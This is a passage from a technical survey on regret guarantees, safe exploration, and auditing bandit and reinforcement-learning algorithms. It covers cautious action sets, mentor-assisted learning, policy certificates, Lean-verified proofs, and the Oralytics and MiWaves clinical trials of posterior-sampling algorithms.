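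Cohen and colleagues also explain that an algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often does only slightly worse than expected, but one designed for environments in which every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically, because its analysis leaves out catastrophes.

### Cautious action sets

Russo and Van Roy suggest limiting the actions from which posterior sampling may choose. In their linear example, a confidence set for the unknown weights gives every action a a worst plausible reward w_t(a), the lowest average reward that any weights in the set assign to it. The cautious set C_t contains the actions whose worst plausible reward comes within α of the highest one:

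$$C_t=\left\{a:\ w_t(a)\ge\max_{b}\,w_t(b)-\alpha\right\}.$$

A simpler case with three unrelated actions shows the effect. Suppose the plausible averages are 0.5 to 0.7 for the first action, 0.4 to 0.9 for the second and 0 to 1 for the third. With α = 0.15, the system may take the first two actions but not the third. The matching argument still works because the history determines the cautious set, and posterior sampling takes each action in that set with the probability that it is the best action in the set.

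But regret now compares the system with the best cautious action, so if the third action really averages 0.95, the bound doesn't count the loss from never taking it. Russo and Van Roy conclude that in many settings the system either becomes nearly optimal or reaches a point where any better decision is unacceptably risky.

Cautious sets suit a certificate well because an auditor can recompute them from the log and confirm that the system never left them. Unlike a regret bound, they limit which actions the system explores. However, their protection is only as good as the confidence set, which depends on the model class. They also constrain only an action's average reward, and an action with a good average can still cause a rare disaster.

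### Asking for help

Another way to avoid dangerous trials is to let someone else choose in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must be safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if asked to approve it.

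Mentee is too demanding to compute exactly and needs a prior that includes the true environment. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a mentor's action for one input is almost as good for a similar input. In their model, each round's reward is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the system's.

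They first prove that, without further restrictions, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment, even if the mentor would always avoid it. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, their algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking both tend to zero. They require total regret to tend to zero because the usual requirement, that average regret per round tends to zero, would still allow a catastrophe.

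The algorithm never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so an auditor can't use its log to check whether similar inputs are similarly safe. This assumption has to come from outside knowledge, as a slope limit does. The auditor can count the requests for help, though, so the share of decisions the system makes alone is easy to certify.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to MDPs with irreversible effects, infinitely many states and no resets. Both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had already trained simulated robots to recognise irreversible states, such as an object pushed off a table, and to ask for help when they entered one. Their method needed fewer human interventions than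 earlier methods, but the robots had to learn which states were irreversible.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a system that has no mentor but can abstain from acting on an input, in a setting where mistakes can be arbitrarily bad. An algorithm that always acts on the first input in order to learn can have infinite expected regret. Acting only on inputs that are familiar enough leads to low average regret if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the system cannot explore safely, and no algorithm can make its average regret per round tend to zero.

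## Can a regret guarantee be checked while the system runs?

Even if the environment meets every assumption, an overseer can't observe regret directly. Suppose a system averages 0.60 per round over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is about zero if the best action also averages 0.60, but about 3,000 if an action it has never tried averages 0.90, and the log is the same in both cases. An overseer can still get upper limits on regret and sometimes show that a claimed bound is false. The amount of exploration is easier to check, because counting exploratory choices requires no regret theory.

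### A ceiling before each episode

The policy certificates of Dann and colleagues limit regret episode by episode. Besides the ceiling ε_k on the shortfall Δ_k = V⋆(M⋆) − V(π_k, M⋆), the algorithm outputs an interval I_k for the expected return of its policy π_k before each episode k. Formally, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi_k,M^{\star})\in I_k\ \text{ and }\ \Delta_k\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every }k,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\le F(n,\delta)\ \text{ for every }n,$$

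where F is a known formula. A stricter version limits the number of episodes in which the ceiling exceeds any given threshold.

Adding up the shortfalls turns the certificates into a regret bound:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\ \le\ F(n,\delta).$$

An overseer can calculate the sum of the ceilings from the log. This sum can be much smaller than F, and it bounds the regret of the actual run, not just the average regret over runs.

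An optimistic algorithm already computes a value U_k that is at least V⋆(M⋆) with high probability. It only has to add a pessimistic value L_k for its own policy. Since no policy is better than the optimal one,

$$L_k\le V(\pi_k,M^{\star})\le V^{\star}(M^{\star})\le U_k,$$

so the interval is [L_k, U_k] and the ceiling is U_k − L_k. With U_k = 7.5 and L_k = 6.8, for example, the policy's expected return is between 6.8 and 7.5, and no policy can beat it by more than 0.7.

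In a bandit problem, a UCB algorithm's ceiling is the width of the chosen action's confidence interval, which the regret proof already uses. Suppose a UCB algorithm uses Russo and Van Roy's intervals for a million rounds in the ten-action example. Setting the indices equal, as in the earlier prediction for UCB1, suggests that it takes each inferior action about 7,100 times. The last rounds then look roughly like this:

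| Action taken | Ceiling | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (the best) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Any other action | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Over the whole run, the published ceilings add up to about 60,000. This is about half the theorem's bound of 116,600, but still about nine times the true regret of about 6,400.

Pessimistic values are harder to compute when actions affect later states. The policy depends on the same data as the estimated model, so its true value varies with that data, while a confidence interval needs a fixed target. Dann and colleagues put the interval around the optimal values, which are fixed, and subtract a bound on how far the policy's values can fall below them. This bound is the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values at the next step, which the algorithm has already computed because it plans backwards. The same difference allows a tighter exploration bonus, so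 computing certificates also improves the algorithm's regret bound.

The explicit constants are large. In the system with S = 20 states, 5 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, the margin that the algorithm adds to each estimate includes a term of 45SH²φ². For δ = 0.01, φ² is roughly 10 divided by the number of visits to the state-action pair, so this term exceeds 1, the largest reward in a step, until the pair has had about 920,000 visits. Until some pair reaches that number, the ceiling stays at 10, the largest possible loss. Dann and colleagues also give a version of the algorithm with the same guarantee and tighter bounds in practice.

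They tested certificates in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, in which rewards also depended on a context of ten numbers that the algorithm saw before each episode. A context might describe a patient or a customer. After two million episodes, the distribution of contexts changed, and both the shortfall and the ceiling jumped. The correlation between them was 0.94, so the ceiling rose and fell with the shortfall, though the two weren't necessarily close in size. The algorithm could see the unfamiliar contexts, and the rule linking contexts to rewards stayed the same. If that rule had changed instead, the algorithm would have computed its ceilings from outdated data, and they could have been too low.

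Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its ceiling is below a chosen tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise. But if a person takes over in every episode with a high ceiling, the system gets data only on the person's choices. Its ceiling for unfamiliar cases may then stay high unless the person tries a range of actions.

### Why posterior sampling gives no ceiling by itself

Plain posterior sampling doesn't compute an optimistic or pessimistic value. The sampled MDP's optimal value equals the true MDP's only on average over the prior, so in many episodes it is too low to be an upper bound.

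The posterior does give an expected shortfall. In the 100-round log of the ten-action example, the best action's average has a posterior mean of about 0.74. The system takes action 8, which has a posterior mean of 0.50, so the expected shortfall is about 0.24. The true shortfall is 0.10. But 0.24 is an average over plausible environments, not an upper limit, and it depends on the prior.

An operator can compute confidence bounds alongside posterior sampling and publish the ceiling

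$$\max_b U_t(b)-L_t(a_t),$$

which is valid for any algorithm as long as the bounds hold. However, the matching argument doesn't ensure that these ceilings add up to a small total. It concerns the bound of the best action, U_t(a⋆), which can be far below the largest bound.

In the earlier example with a badly wrong prior, the safe action was known to pay off half the time, and posterior sampling almost never tried the risky one. Confidence bounds that ignore the prior give the untried action an upper bound of 1, so the ceiling stays at 0.5 in every round. That is twice the true loss in the environments where the risky action is better, but the overseer can correctly conclude from it that the system has not ruled out a much better action. The expected shortfall computed from posterior sampling's own posterior would be almost zero. Computing such a ceiling for PSRL requires an optimistic plan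 before every episode, which removes one of the method's practical advantages.

### Testing a claimed bound against another learner

An overseer may know only a system's rewards and the regret bound its designers claim, with no access to its internal values. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) develops a test for this situation that compares two or more learners in the same environment.

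Suppose learner i has run for n_i rounds with an average reward of û_i, and its designers claim a regret of at most R_i(n_i). Let e_i be a margin for sampling error. If the claim is true, the best policy's average reward is at most û_i + R_i(n_i)/n_i + e_i. Another learner j can't do better on average than the best policy, so the best policy's average reward is at least û_j − e_j. The test rejects learner i's claim if these two limits contradict each other:

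$$\hat u_i+\frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i}+e_i<\hat u_j-e_j.$$

For example, suppose learner A averages 0.60 over 10,000 rounds and its designers claim a regret of at most 200, or 0.02 per round. If the claim is true and the sampling error is 0.02, the best policy averages at most 0.60 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.64. But if learner B averages 0.70 with the same sampling error, the best policy averages at least 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best policy can't meet both limits, so the claim about learner A is false.

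Pacchiano and colleagues use the test to choose among learners during operation. Their algorithm always runs the learner with the smallest claimed regret bound so far, which keeps the bounds balanced, and drops any learner that fails the test. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops a learner whose bound holds. The algorithm can be used to try UCB algorithms with smaller bonuses than the theory prescribes. Smaller bonuses often yield more reward in practice, but a bonus that is too small can cause regret proportional to the number of rounds.

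The test can refute a bound but never confirm it, because it compares a learner with the best available learner rather than with the best policy. If two greedy systems are both stuck on actions worth 0.5, the test will never refute either system's claimed bound, even if an untried action is worth 0.9. The test also misses moderate violations because of its margins. If learner B follows the best policy, the test detects a violation by learner A only when A's true loss exceeds about 0.06 per round, three times the claimed amount.

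A loose bound may be impossible to refute. Russo and Van Roy's bound of 9,590 for 10,000 rounds allows an average loss of 0.96 per round, so learner A would pass the test even if the best policy averaged 1. The test also applies only to bounds that hold in nearly every run, because one bad run doesn't contradict a bound on regret averaged over runs or over a prior.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that if at least one learner in the group keeps to its claimed bound, the regret of every learner remaining after the test is at most a multiple of that learner's bound, plus sampling error. But an observer can't tell from the rewards whether the group contains such a learner. The comparison also requires running learner B for enough rounds of its own, some of which may be exploratory.

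### Estimating regret without a claimed bound

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) removed the need for a claimed bound. It describes each learner by its regret coefficient, d, defined as its regret divided by √n. One of the paper's two algorithms, D³RB, starts with a low estimate of d and doubles that estimate whenever the test rejects it. The other, ED²RB, estimates d directly from the difference between the learner's average reward and the highest average in the group.

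In the example, a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds corresponds to d = 2. The test rejects both d = 2 and d = 4, since even d = 4 gives only 0.60 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.66, which is below 0.68. It accepts d = 8, which corresponds to a regret of 800. If the best policy averages 0.70, the true regret is 1,000 and the true coefficient is 10. So D³RB's estimate can be too low even when the group includes a learner that follows the best policy.

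These algorithms are useful when a learner's results vary greatly from run to run. In one test, all the learners were copies of the same bandit algorithm, and their results differed only by chance. D³RB had an average regret of 431, compared with 6,404 for a rule that always followed the copy with the best average so far. A simple UCB rule for choosing among the copies did almost as well, with an average regret of 574. In another bandit test, the UCB rule beat D³RB, with 918 against 1,608.

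*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) applied D³RB to deep reinforcement learning, where the learners are neural networks and usually have no regret bound. On four Atari games, D³RB chose among three network designs for DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and did about as well as the best design alone. It gave the best design 58% of the episodes in Pong but 41% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the runner-up got 40%.

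They also compared ways of choosing a learning rate for PPO, a widely used policy-training method, on simulated robots. A UCB rule did best early on but then stayed with a learning rate that was no longer the best, because the learners' average rewards changed during training. D³RB adapted better. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

One of their theorems shows how many copies are enough to protect against unlucky runs. If a single run violates a regret bound with probability γ, then ln δ/ln γ copies, rounded up, reduce the chance that all of them violate it to at most δ. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, three copies are enough. The copies must fail independently, so adding more doesn't help against a flaw they all share, such as a wrong prior.

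### Auditing exploration from logged probabilities

An auditor can check how often a system explores without knowing anything about regret. Suppose the system logs the probability of each action before it acts. Let p_t be the logged probability that it will take an action other than its highest-rated one in round t, and let X_t be 1 if it does so and 0 otherwise. If the log is truthful, X_t − p_t has a mean of zero given everything that happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives

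$$P\left(\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right|\ge x\right)\le 2e^{-2x^2/T}.$$

For T = 10,000 and x = 136, the right-hand side is just under 0.05. So with 95% probability, the number of exploratory choices in 10,000 decisions is within about 136 of the sum of the probabilities of exploring at each decision. The argument uses only the system's own randomness, so the bound holds whatever the environment does, even if rewards drift or depend on each other, and even if the system's prior is wrong.

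The margin of 136 applies to a single check after 10,000 decisions. An auditor who wants to check continuously needs a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. The inequality that Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile use for rewards also works for exploratory choices, and it gives a margin of about 208 after 10,000 decisions.

When exploration is rare, an inequality that uses the variance gives a smaller margin. If every p_t is 0.05, the expected number of exploratory choices is 500, and Freedman's inequality reduces the margin from 136 to about 60. A system that logs a rate of 5% but actually explores in 8% of rounds would make about 800 exploratory choices, enough to detect the discrepancy with either margin. At a true rate of 6%, the excess would be about 100, which is likely to be detected only with the smaller margin.

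A correct total doesn't prove that each logged probability is correct. A system could log 5% for every user but explore 10% of the time for half of them and never for the other half. The auditor should also check groups of rounds, selected using only information available before each action. For a group of 1,000 rounds, the margin is about 43. If the seed of the random number generator is saved, the auditor can run a stricter check by repeating every draw and comparing the resulting actions with those in the log.

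For posterior sampling, the probabilities usually have no simple formula, so the system must estimate them by numerical integration or repeated draws. A consistent error of 0.01 per round would shift the sum by 100 over 10,000 rounds, almost as much as the margin. PSRL makes one draw per episode, so an auditor could count the episodes in which it follows a policy other than the one it rates highest.

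UCB algorithms are deterministic, so p_t is always 0 or 1 and the margin disappears. The auditor can count the exploratory choices in the log. A single action that doesn't match the recomputed indices shows that the system is not running the stated algorithm, provided the auditor knows the tie-breaking rule and when each reward arrived.

None of these checks predicts how much the system will explore in future, because later probabilities depend on later rewards. For example, when two actions are equally good, two runs of posterior sampling can explore by very different amounts and both pass the audit.

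A limit on future exploration has to be built into the system. An operator could let a system explore only until the probabilities p_t add up to 348, then make it always take the highest-rated action. With probability at least 0.99, it would make at most 500 exploratory choices in 10,000 rounds, in any environment. This satisfies the sample certificate for the ten-action system without assuming that average rewards stay the same. A counter that stops exploration after 500 exploratory choices would make the limit certain. But with either limit, the system no longer runs the algorithm the regret theorem covers, and it may stop exploring before it finds the best action.

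### Checking the proof and checking the system

Several research groups have verified regret theorems with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Such checks are useful because the UCBVI and PSRL analyses both contained errors in their constants. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists more serious cases, including a published convergence result that its authors later found to be entirely wrong. Zhang used the proof assistant Lean to verify that Q-learning eventually finds the optimal values. That theorem assumes a fixed rule for choosing actions, so it doesn't cover regret or how much a learning system explores.

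For bandits, Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, provide a formal proof of a UCB regret bound. Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* explains the theorem, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]\le\sum_a\left(\frac{8c\sigma^2\ln(T+1)}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a(2+2C)\right).$$

Here σ² bounds the noise, c sets the size of the bonus, and C is a sum that depends on c and T. Setting cσ² = 1 matches UCB1's bonus. For a million rounds of the ten-action example, the logarithmic part is then about 9,950, compared with a predicted regret of 2,240.

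The theorem explicitly assumes that this UCB algorithm chooses the actions, that the reward distribution depends only on the action just taken and doesn't change over time, and that the noise is light-tailed. Lean confirms that the bound follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold for a particular website or clinic. An auditor can check the first assumption by recomputing the actions from the log, but can only partly test the other two.

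Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In the formula above, the best action has a gap of zero, so its term divides by zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the term drops out of the sum, as intended. In another theorem, the same convention could hide a mistake.

Machine-checked proofs cover only some of the relevant theory. Faber's *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (2025) verifies a UCB regret bound in the proof assistant Isabelle. In April 2026, the Lean Machine Learning library listed regret bounds for only UCB and Explore-Then-Commit, which tries every action a fixed number of times and then keeps the best one. It listed none for posterior sampling. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) includes Lean proofs of regret bounds for two other online learning methods, but its probabilistic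 statements have only ordinary written proofs.

*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (Basu, 2026) uses OFUL, a UCB algorithm for linear models, to search for semiconductor materials. In the largest search, a modified version replaced 81% of the compute-intensive calculations with predictions that take less compute. OFUL's regret bound doesn't account for errors in those predictions, so Basu separately analyzed whether the errors can build up, and verified this stability analysis in Lean with 57 theorems and no unfinished proofs.

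Basu took the regret bound from earlier work and compared it with the regret in 60 simulated runs, where the best candidate was known, and no run exceeded the bound. This is weak evidence that OFUL works well, because its average regret in the simulations was 276, almost the same as the 280 for random choice. However, the best candidate OFUL found was usually better than the best one random choice found.

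Even if a system runs the algorithm from the theorem, its code differs from the mathematical version. LeanBandits' *Practical Algorithms* explains that the theorems use exact real numbers but computers use rounded ones, so the theorems don't apply directly to the running program. The project plans to generate the program automatically from the formal definition, which would leave the translation as the only difference between them. In most published work, researchers describe the algorithm in pseudocode but test a separately written program, which may include undocumented changes. Recomputing actions from the log tests the running program itself, but only in situations that have already occurred.

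## How does posterior sampling in real use differ from the analysed algorithm?

Posterior sampling in real use can differ greatly from the algorithm in the theorems. The Oralytics dental-health trial, which ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024, used posterior sampling to decide when a phone app should prompt people to brush their teeth well. The research team changed the algorithm in several ways, and none of the regret bounds described so far covers the modified version. But one change, a lower limit on the probability of each action, makes it much easier to certify a minimum of exploration.

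### The Oralytics algorithm

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial enrolled 79 dental patients, about five every two weeks. Each participant got an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. The algorithm decided every morning and evening for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt, a total of 140 decisions per participant. An engineering fault corrupted the data of seven participants, leaving usable data from 72.

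Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the design:

1. Score each brushing session by its length in seconds, minus the time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The reward is this score minus a penalty for prompting someone who has recently received many prompts.
2. Describe the participant's situation by five features: the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. A linear model with five unknown weights predicts the effect x of a prompt on the reward.
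3. Every Sunday, update the posterior over the weights with the data from all participants.
4. At each decision, average the function ρ(x) below over the posterior, and send a prompt with the resulting probability.

$$\rho(x)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+5e^{-0.515x}}$$

Strict posterior sampling would instead use a function that is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. (The document gives the constant 5 as 3 in one place, but only 5 produces the stated probability of 0.3 for a prompt with no effect. An auditor who recomputed the probabilities with 3 would get 0.35 and might report a fault.)

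### A floor under exploration

The function keeps every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The team wanted enough data on both actions to estimate the effect of prompts after the trial. But these limits break the matching argument, which requires the chance of taking an action to equal the probability that it is the best. Let π_t be the chance of sending a prompt, p_t the posterior probability that sending one is better, and U_t(1) and U_t(0) the upper bounds for sending and not sending. The difference in bounds, which averages zero under strict posterior sampling, now averages

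$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_t(a^{\star})-U_t(a_t)\mid H_t\right]=(p_t-\pi_t)\left(U_t(1)-U_t(0)\right).$$

Once the data make it almost certain that a prompt helps, p_t is close to 1 but π_t is still at most 0.8. The right-hand side then stays at or above 0.2 times the effect of a prompt, however much data the system collects.

Regret therefore grows in proportion to time. If a prompt always adds 10 seconds of good brushing, the system loses at least 2 seconds per decision on average, or 280 seconds over a participant's 140 decisions. Even a much lower floor can add substantial regret over a long run. In the ten-action example, a floor of 1% per action would produce regret of at least 9,000 over a million rounds, four times the amount predicted for UCB1.

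In return, the floor guarantees exploration without any regret theory. Each participant's expected number of prompts is at least 28, as is the expected number of decisions not to prompt, and the probability of 17 or more of each is above 0.98. These numbers hold for any participant and any reward model, as long as the software applies the stated probabilities. The floor also rules out runs in which posterior sampling almost stops trying one of two similar actions, because the system takes its lower-rated action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

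The regret caused by the floor is easy to separate from the rest. Without the smoothing, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would amount to tossing a fair coin in 40% of decisions and using strict posterior sampling in the other 60%. The coin tosses add regret of 0.2 times the size of the effect per decision on average, and the matching argument still works for the posterior-sampling part. A certificate could therefore combine a guaranteed minimum of exploration with an ordinary bound on the remaining regret, if the proof's other assumptions held.

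### Smoothing the choice

When two actions are equally good, their probabilities converge under the smooth function but stay unpredictable under strict posterior sampling. The table shows the probability of a prompt once there is enough data to estimate its effect precisely.

| Effect of a prompt (seconds) | Strict posterior sampling | Oralytics | Oralytics' average loss per decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
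| −5 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 0 | unpredictable | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 2.2 |

Smoothing breaks the same step of the proof as the limits do. When the effect is 3 seconds, smoothing lowers the probability of a prompt from the upper limit of 0.8 to 0.49, even though the prompt helps. Compared with the limits alone, smoothing adds a loss of at most about one second per decision, but the total extra loss also grows in proportion to time.

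Exploration becomes easier to predict, but only after a lot of data. The function rises from near 0.2 to near 0.8 over roughly ten seconds, so the posterior has to be narrower than that before the smoothing makes much difference. With an assumed noise standard deviation of 62 seconds and a prompt probability of 0.3, estimating the average effect to within a standard error of 2 seconds takes about 4,600 decisions, over 40% of the trial's 11,060. Estimating the effect in a particular situation takes more.

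### Weekly updates and old schedules

Weekly updates break less of the proof. The matching argument still holds given the data available at the last update, as it does when PSRL keeps one draw for a whole episode. The sum of the interval widths changes, because the widths can't shrink between updates. For each action, the extra width in a week is at most the number of decisions in that week times the amount by which the interval shrinks at the next update. These reductions add up to at most the initial width, so the total extra regret per action is at most the largest number of decisions between updates times the largest possible loss.

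In Oralytics, the longest wait for an update came at the start, when the algorithm used only its prior until the first Sunday after the 15th participant had joined. The team expected this to take about five weeks, or roughly 500 decisions at the planned recruitment rate. In a problem with two actions and no features, the loss from that delay would be at most that of 1,000 entirely wasted decisions, about 9% of the trial. The actual loss was probably far smaller. When Trella and colleagues compared daily and weekly updates in twelve simulated environments, average brushing differed by about 0.2 seconds or less. Weekly updates also make auditing simpler, since all of a week's decisions use the same posterior.

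Phones caused a longer delay because the app could fetch new decisions only when the participant opened it. Every morning, the algorithm therefore produced a schedule for up to 70 days. Decisions for the first day used current data. Those for the rest of the first two weeks used the last known brushing average and assumed the participant had not opened the app, and later decisions were fair coin tosses. With outdated features, the algorithm samples from the posterior for the wrong situation, so the matching argument fails. The exploration guarantee still holds because the probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, but an auditor has to know which schedule each phone was using.

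### One model for everyone

Pooling the participants is a more serious departure, because it assumes that the same weights describe all of them. Suppose that, after the penalty for too many prompts, the effect of a prompt is +10 seconds for three participants in four and −10 seconds for the fourth, and that the features don't distinguish them. The pooled model learns an average effect of 5 seconds and sends each participant a prompt with probability 0.63. The fourth participant loses 6.3 seconds per decision, compared with 2 seconds if the system used the true effect for that person. More data won't correct this, because the true reward function is outside the model class. The floor on exploration still holds for each person, but some could have large losses even when average regret is certified as low.

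The team accepted this risk because 140 noisy decisions are too few to learn much about one person. In simulations based on the trial data, Trella and colleagues found an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. For the participant at the 25th percentile, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile. However, the simulated prompts could never reduce brushing, so the comparison leaves out the participants whom pooling would hurt most.

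The prior came from pilot data on nine people, which suggested that a prompt reduced brushing by 57 seconds on average when all other features were zero. The team considered a harmful effect implausible and set the prior mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 17, which puts the pilot estimate more than three standard deviations from the mean. If this judgement was wrong, the Bayesian regret bound no longer applies. But with the noise level above, this part of the prior carries only about as much weight as data from 60 decisions, and the floor keeps data coming in on both actions. A wrong prior therefore can't stop the system from trying an action, whereas it could in the earlier two-action example.

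The team also modelled the problem as a bandit, although they expected that too many prompts would make people less responsive later. They judged the data too scarce to learn an MDP and used the penalty as a rough substitute. A regret bound for this model would compare rewards only in the situations that arose, so it would not count the loss from earlier prompts that made a participant less responsive.

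The model multiplies the effect of a prompt by A − π, where A is 1 if the system sends a prompt and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of sending one. This factor averages zero in every situation, so a poor model of how well people brush without prompts doesn't systematically distort the estimated effect. This protection holds only if the system randomises and records the correct probabilities.

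### What the monitoring found

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) divides possible faults into three levels. Red faults, such as sending too many or too few prompts or failing to save data, harm participants or the trial's data. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions normally. Green faults need to be documented so analysts can allow for them later. The system also saved the probabilities, random seeds and code versions needed to replay the decisions.

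The trial's log lists 15 yellow faults, each with a response that the team had specified in advance:

| Fault | Days | Participants affected per day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unavailable | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones followed their last schedule |
| Database unreadable | 3 | 1 to 5 | Fair coin tosses for the whole schedule |
| App data missing or unusable | 8 | 1 | Algorithm left the data out of its updates |

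Together these faults affected about 2% of participants' days in the trial. The coin tosses invalidate the matching argument, but they are the easiest part of the system to certify because their probability is always 0.5.

A fault outside the algorithm weakened the exploration guarantee more. Early in the trial, staff noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that sent its schedules to the phones hadn't waited for all of them, so some participants received blank ones. For those participants, the true probability of a prompt was 0, not the 0.2 or more that the algorithm had calculated. An audit of the algorithm's log would not have revealed this, so a certificate has to cover the actions that people receive.

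A second trial, of MiWaves, had similar problems. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. From March to May 2024, MiWaves decided twice a day whether to send a message to each of 122 participants, who each took part for 30 days. Like Oralytics, it used smoothed posterior sampling with limits of 0.2 and 0.8, but it updated daily and gave each participant individual weights tied to a shared average.

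On the first day, the MiWaves staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive this information. As a result, one participant got the decision meant for another. An audit of the total number of messages would not reveal such a swap. Later the server ran out of memory during an update, and the algorithm kept using its previous posterior until the next day.

Monitoring in both trials found no probabilities outside the limits and no unreasonable numbers of prompts. The second result is slightly surprising for Oralytics, because one of its alarms was for a week without any prompts. At a prompt probability of 0.3, a participant has a 0.7% chance of such a week even if everything works, so about five should occur by chance over the whole trial. Either the probabilities were usually higher than 0.3, or the staff, who checked for these cases by hand, missed some.

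The monitoring covered only technical failures. Trella and colleagues' definition of a learning fault excludes poor starting values, changes in the environment and slow learning. So a clean monitoring record is evidence that the software ran as designed, but not that regret was low.

### Did the algorithm learn?

To find out whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help, Trella and colleagues looked at the posterior mean of a prompt's effect divided by its standard deviation. A value that rises from week to week suggests learning, but chance can produce the same pattern. They tested for this by re-running the trial in simulation:

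1. Fit a model of brushing to each of the 72 participants.
2. Choose one of 16 situations, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing, and change the models so that prompts have no effect there on average.
3. Run the whole trial 500 times with these models and compare the results with the real trial.

The algorithm came to rate prompts as effective in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. The simulations rarely produced such a strong trend. The algorithm learned that prompts were ineffective in the morning for people who had brushed well, received prompts in 45% of recent decisions and opened the app. It also appeared to learn in the morning for people who had brushed poorly, received prompts in 45% of recent decisions and not opened the app, but that result was well within what chance produced.

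This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm learned something, though it would be stronger if the few situations with striking results had been chosen in advance instead of picked from 16. The analysis doesn't measure regret. Even where the algorithm correctly learned that prompts help, it withheld at least 20% of them. All participants used the same algorithm, so the trial had no comparison group to show how much they would have brushed under a different rule.

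The second phase will randomly assign 230 adults to the Oralytics app or to ordinary instructions for 19 weeks, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. The team had planned to start in spring 2025, but Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a start date of January 2026 and an expected completion date of September 2027. No results have appeared yet. The app group also gets feedback, educational material and small rewards, so a difference between the groups would show whether the whole package works, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning when to send prompts.

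## Do the bounds apply to frozen policies and language-model agents?

A regret bound applies to a system only while it runs the analysed algorithm. Oralytics kept learning throughout its trial, but developers usually freeze a policy after training it with reinforcement learning, and the training algorithm's bound then no longer applies to the system's exploration. Language-model agents are a less clear case because their parameters are frozen too, but their choices can still change in response to results in their context, the text the model receives as input. Some come close to running a bandit algorithm this way.

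### Frozen policies

Suppose a developer runs UCB1 for a million rounds in the ten-action example and then freezes the action from a randomly chosen round. UCB1 takes an inferior action in about 2.2% of those rounds, so the frozen action has the same chance of being inferior. If it is, the system loses 0.1 in every later round, or 1,000,000 over the next ten million rounds. The expected loss is about 22,400. If UCB1 kept learning, it would lose only about 580 over the same ten million rounds, according to the earlier prediction for its counts.

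For any training algorithm with regret R over n episodes, a policy drawn at random from training has an average shortfall of R/n per episode. Over n′ episodes of use, its total shortfall averages n′R/n, which grows in proportion to n′ however slowly the training regret grew.

A developer would normally freeze the action with the highest observed average instead. After a million rounds this is almost certainly the best action, and the frozen policy then loses less than UCB1 would. But the evidence for this is the reward estimates, not the regret bound. A frozen policy also can't respond to change. If action 1's average reward dropped, as in the earlier example, the frozen policy would keep choosing it, while UCB1 would eventually switch to another action.

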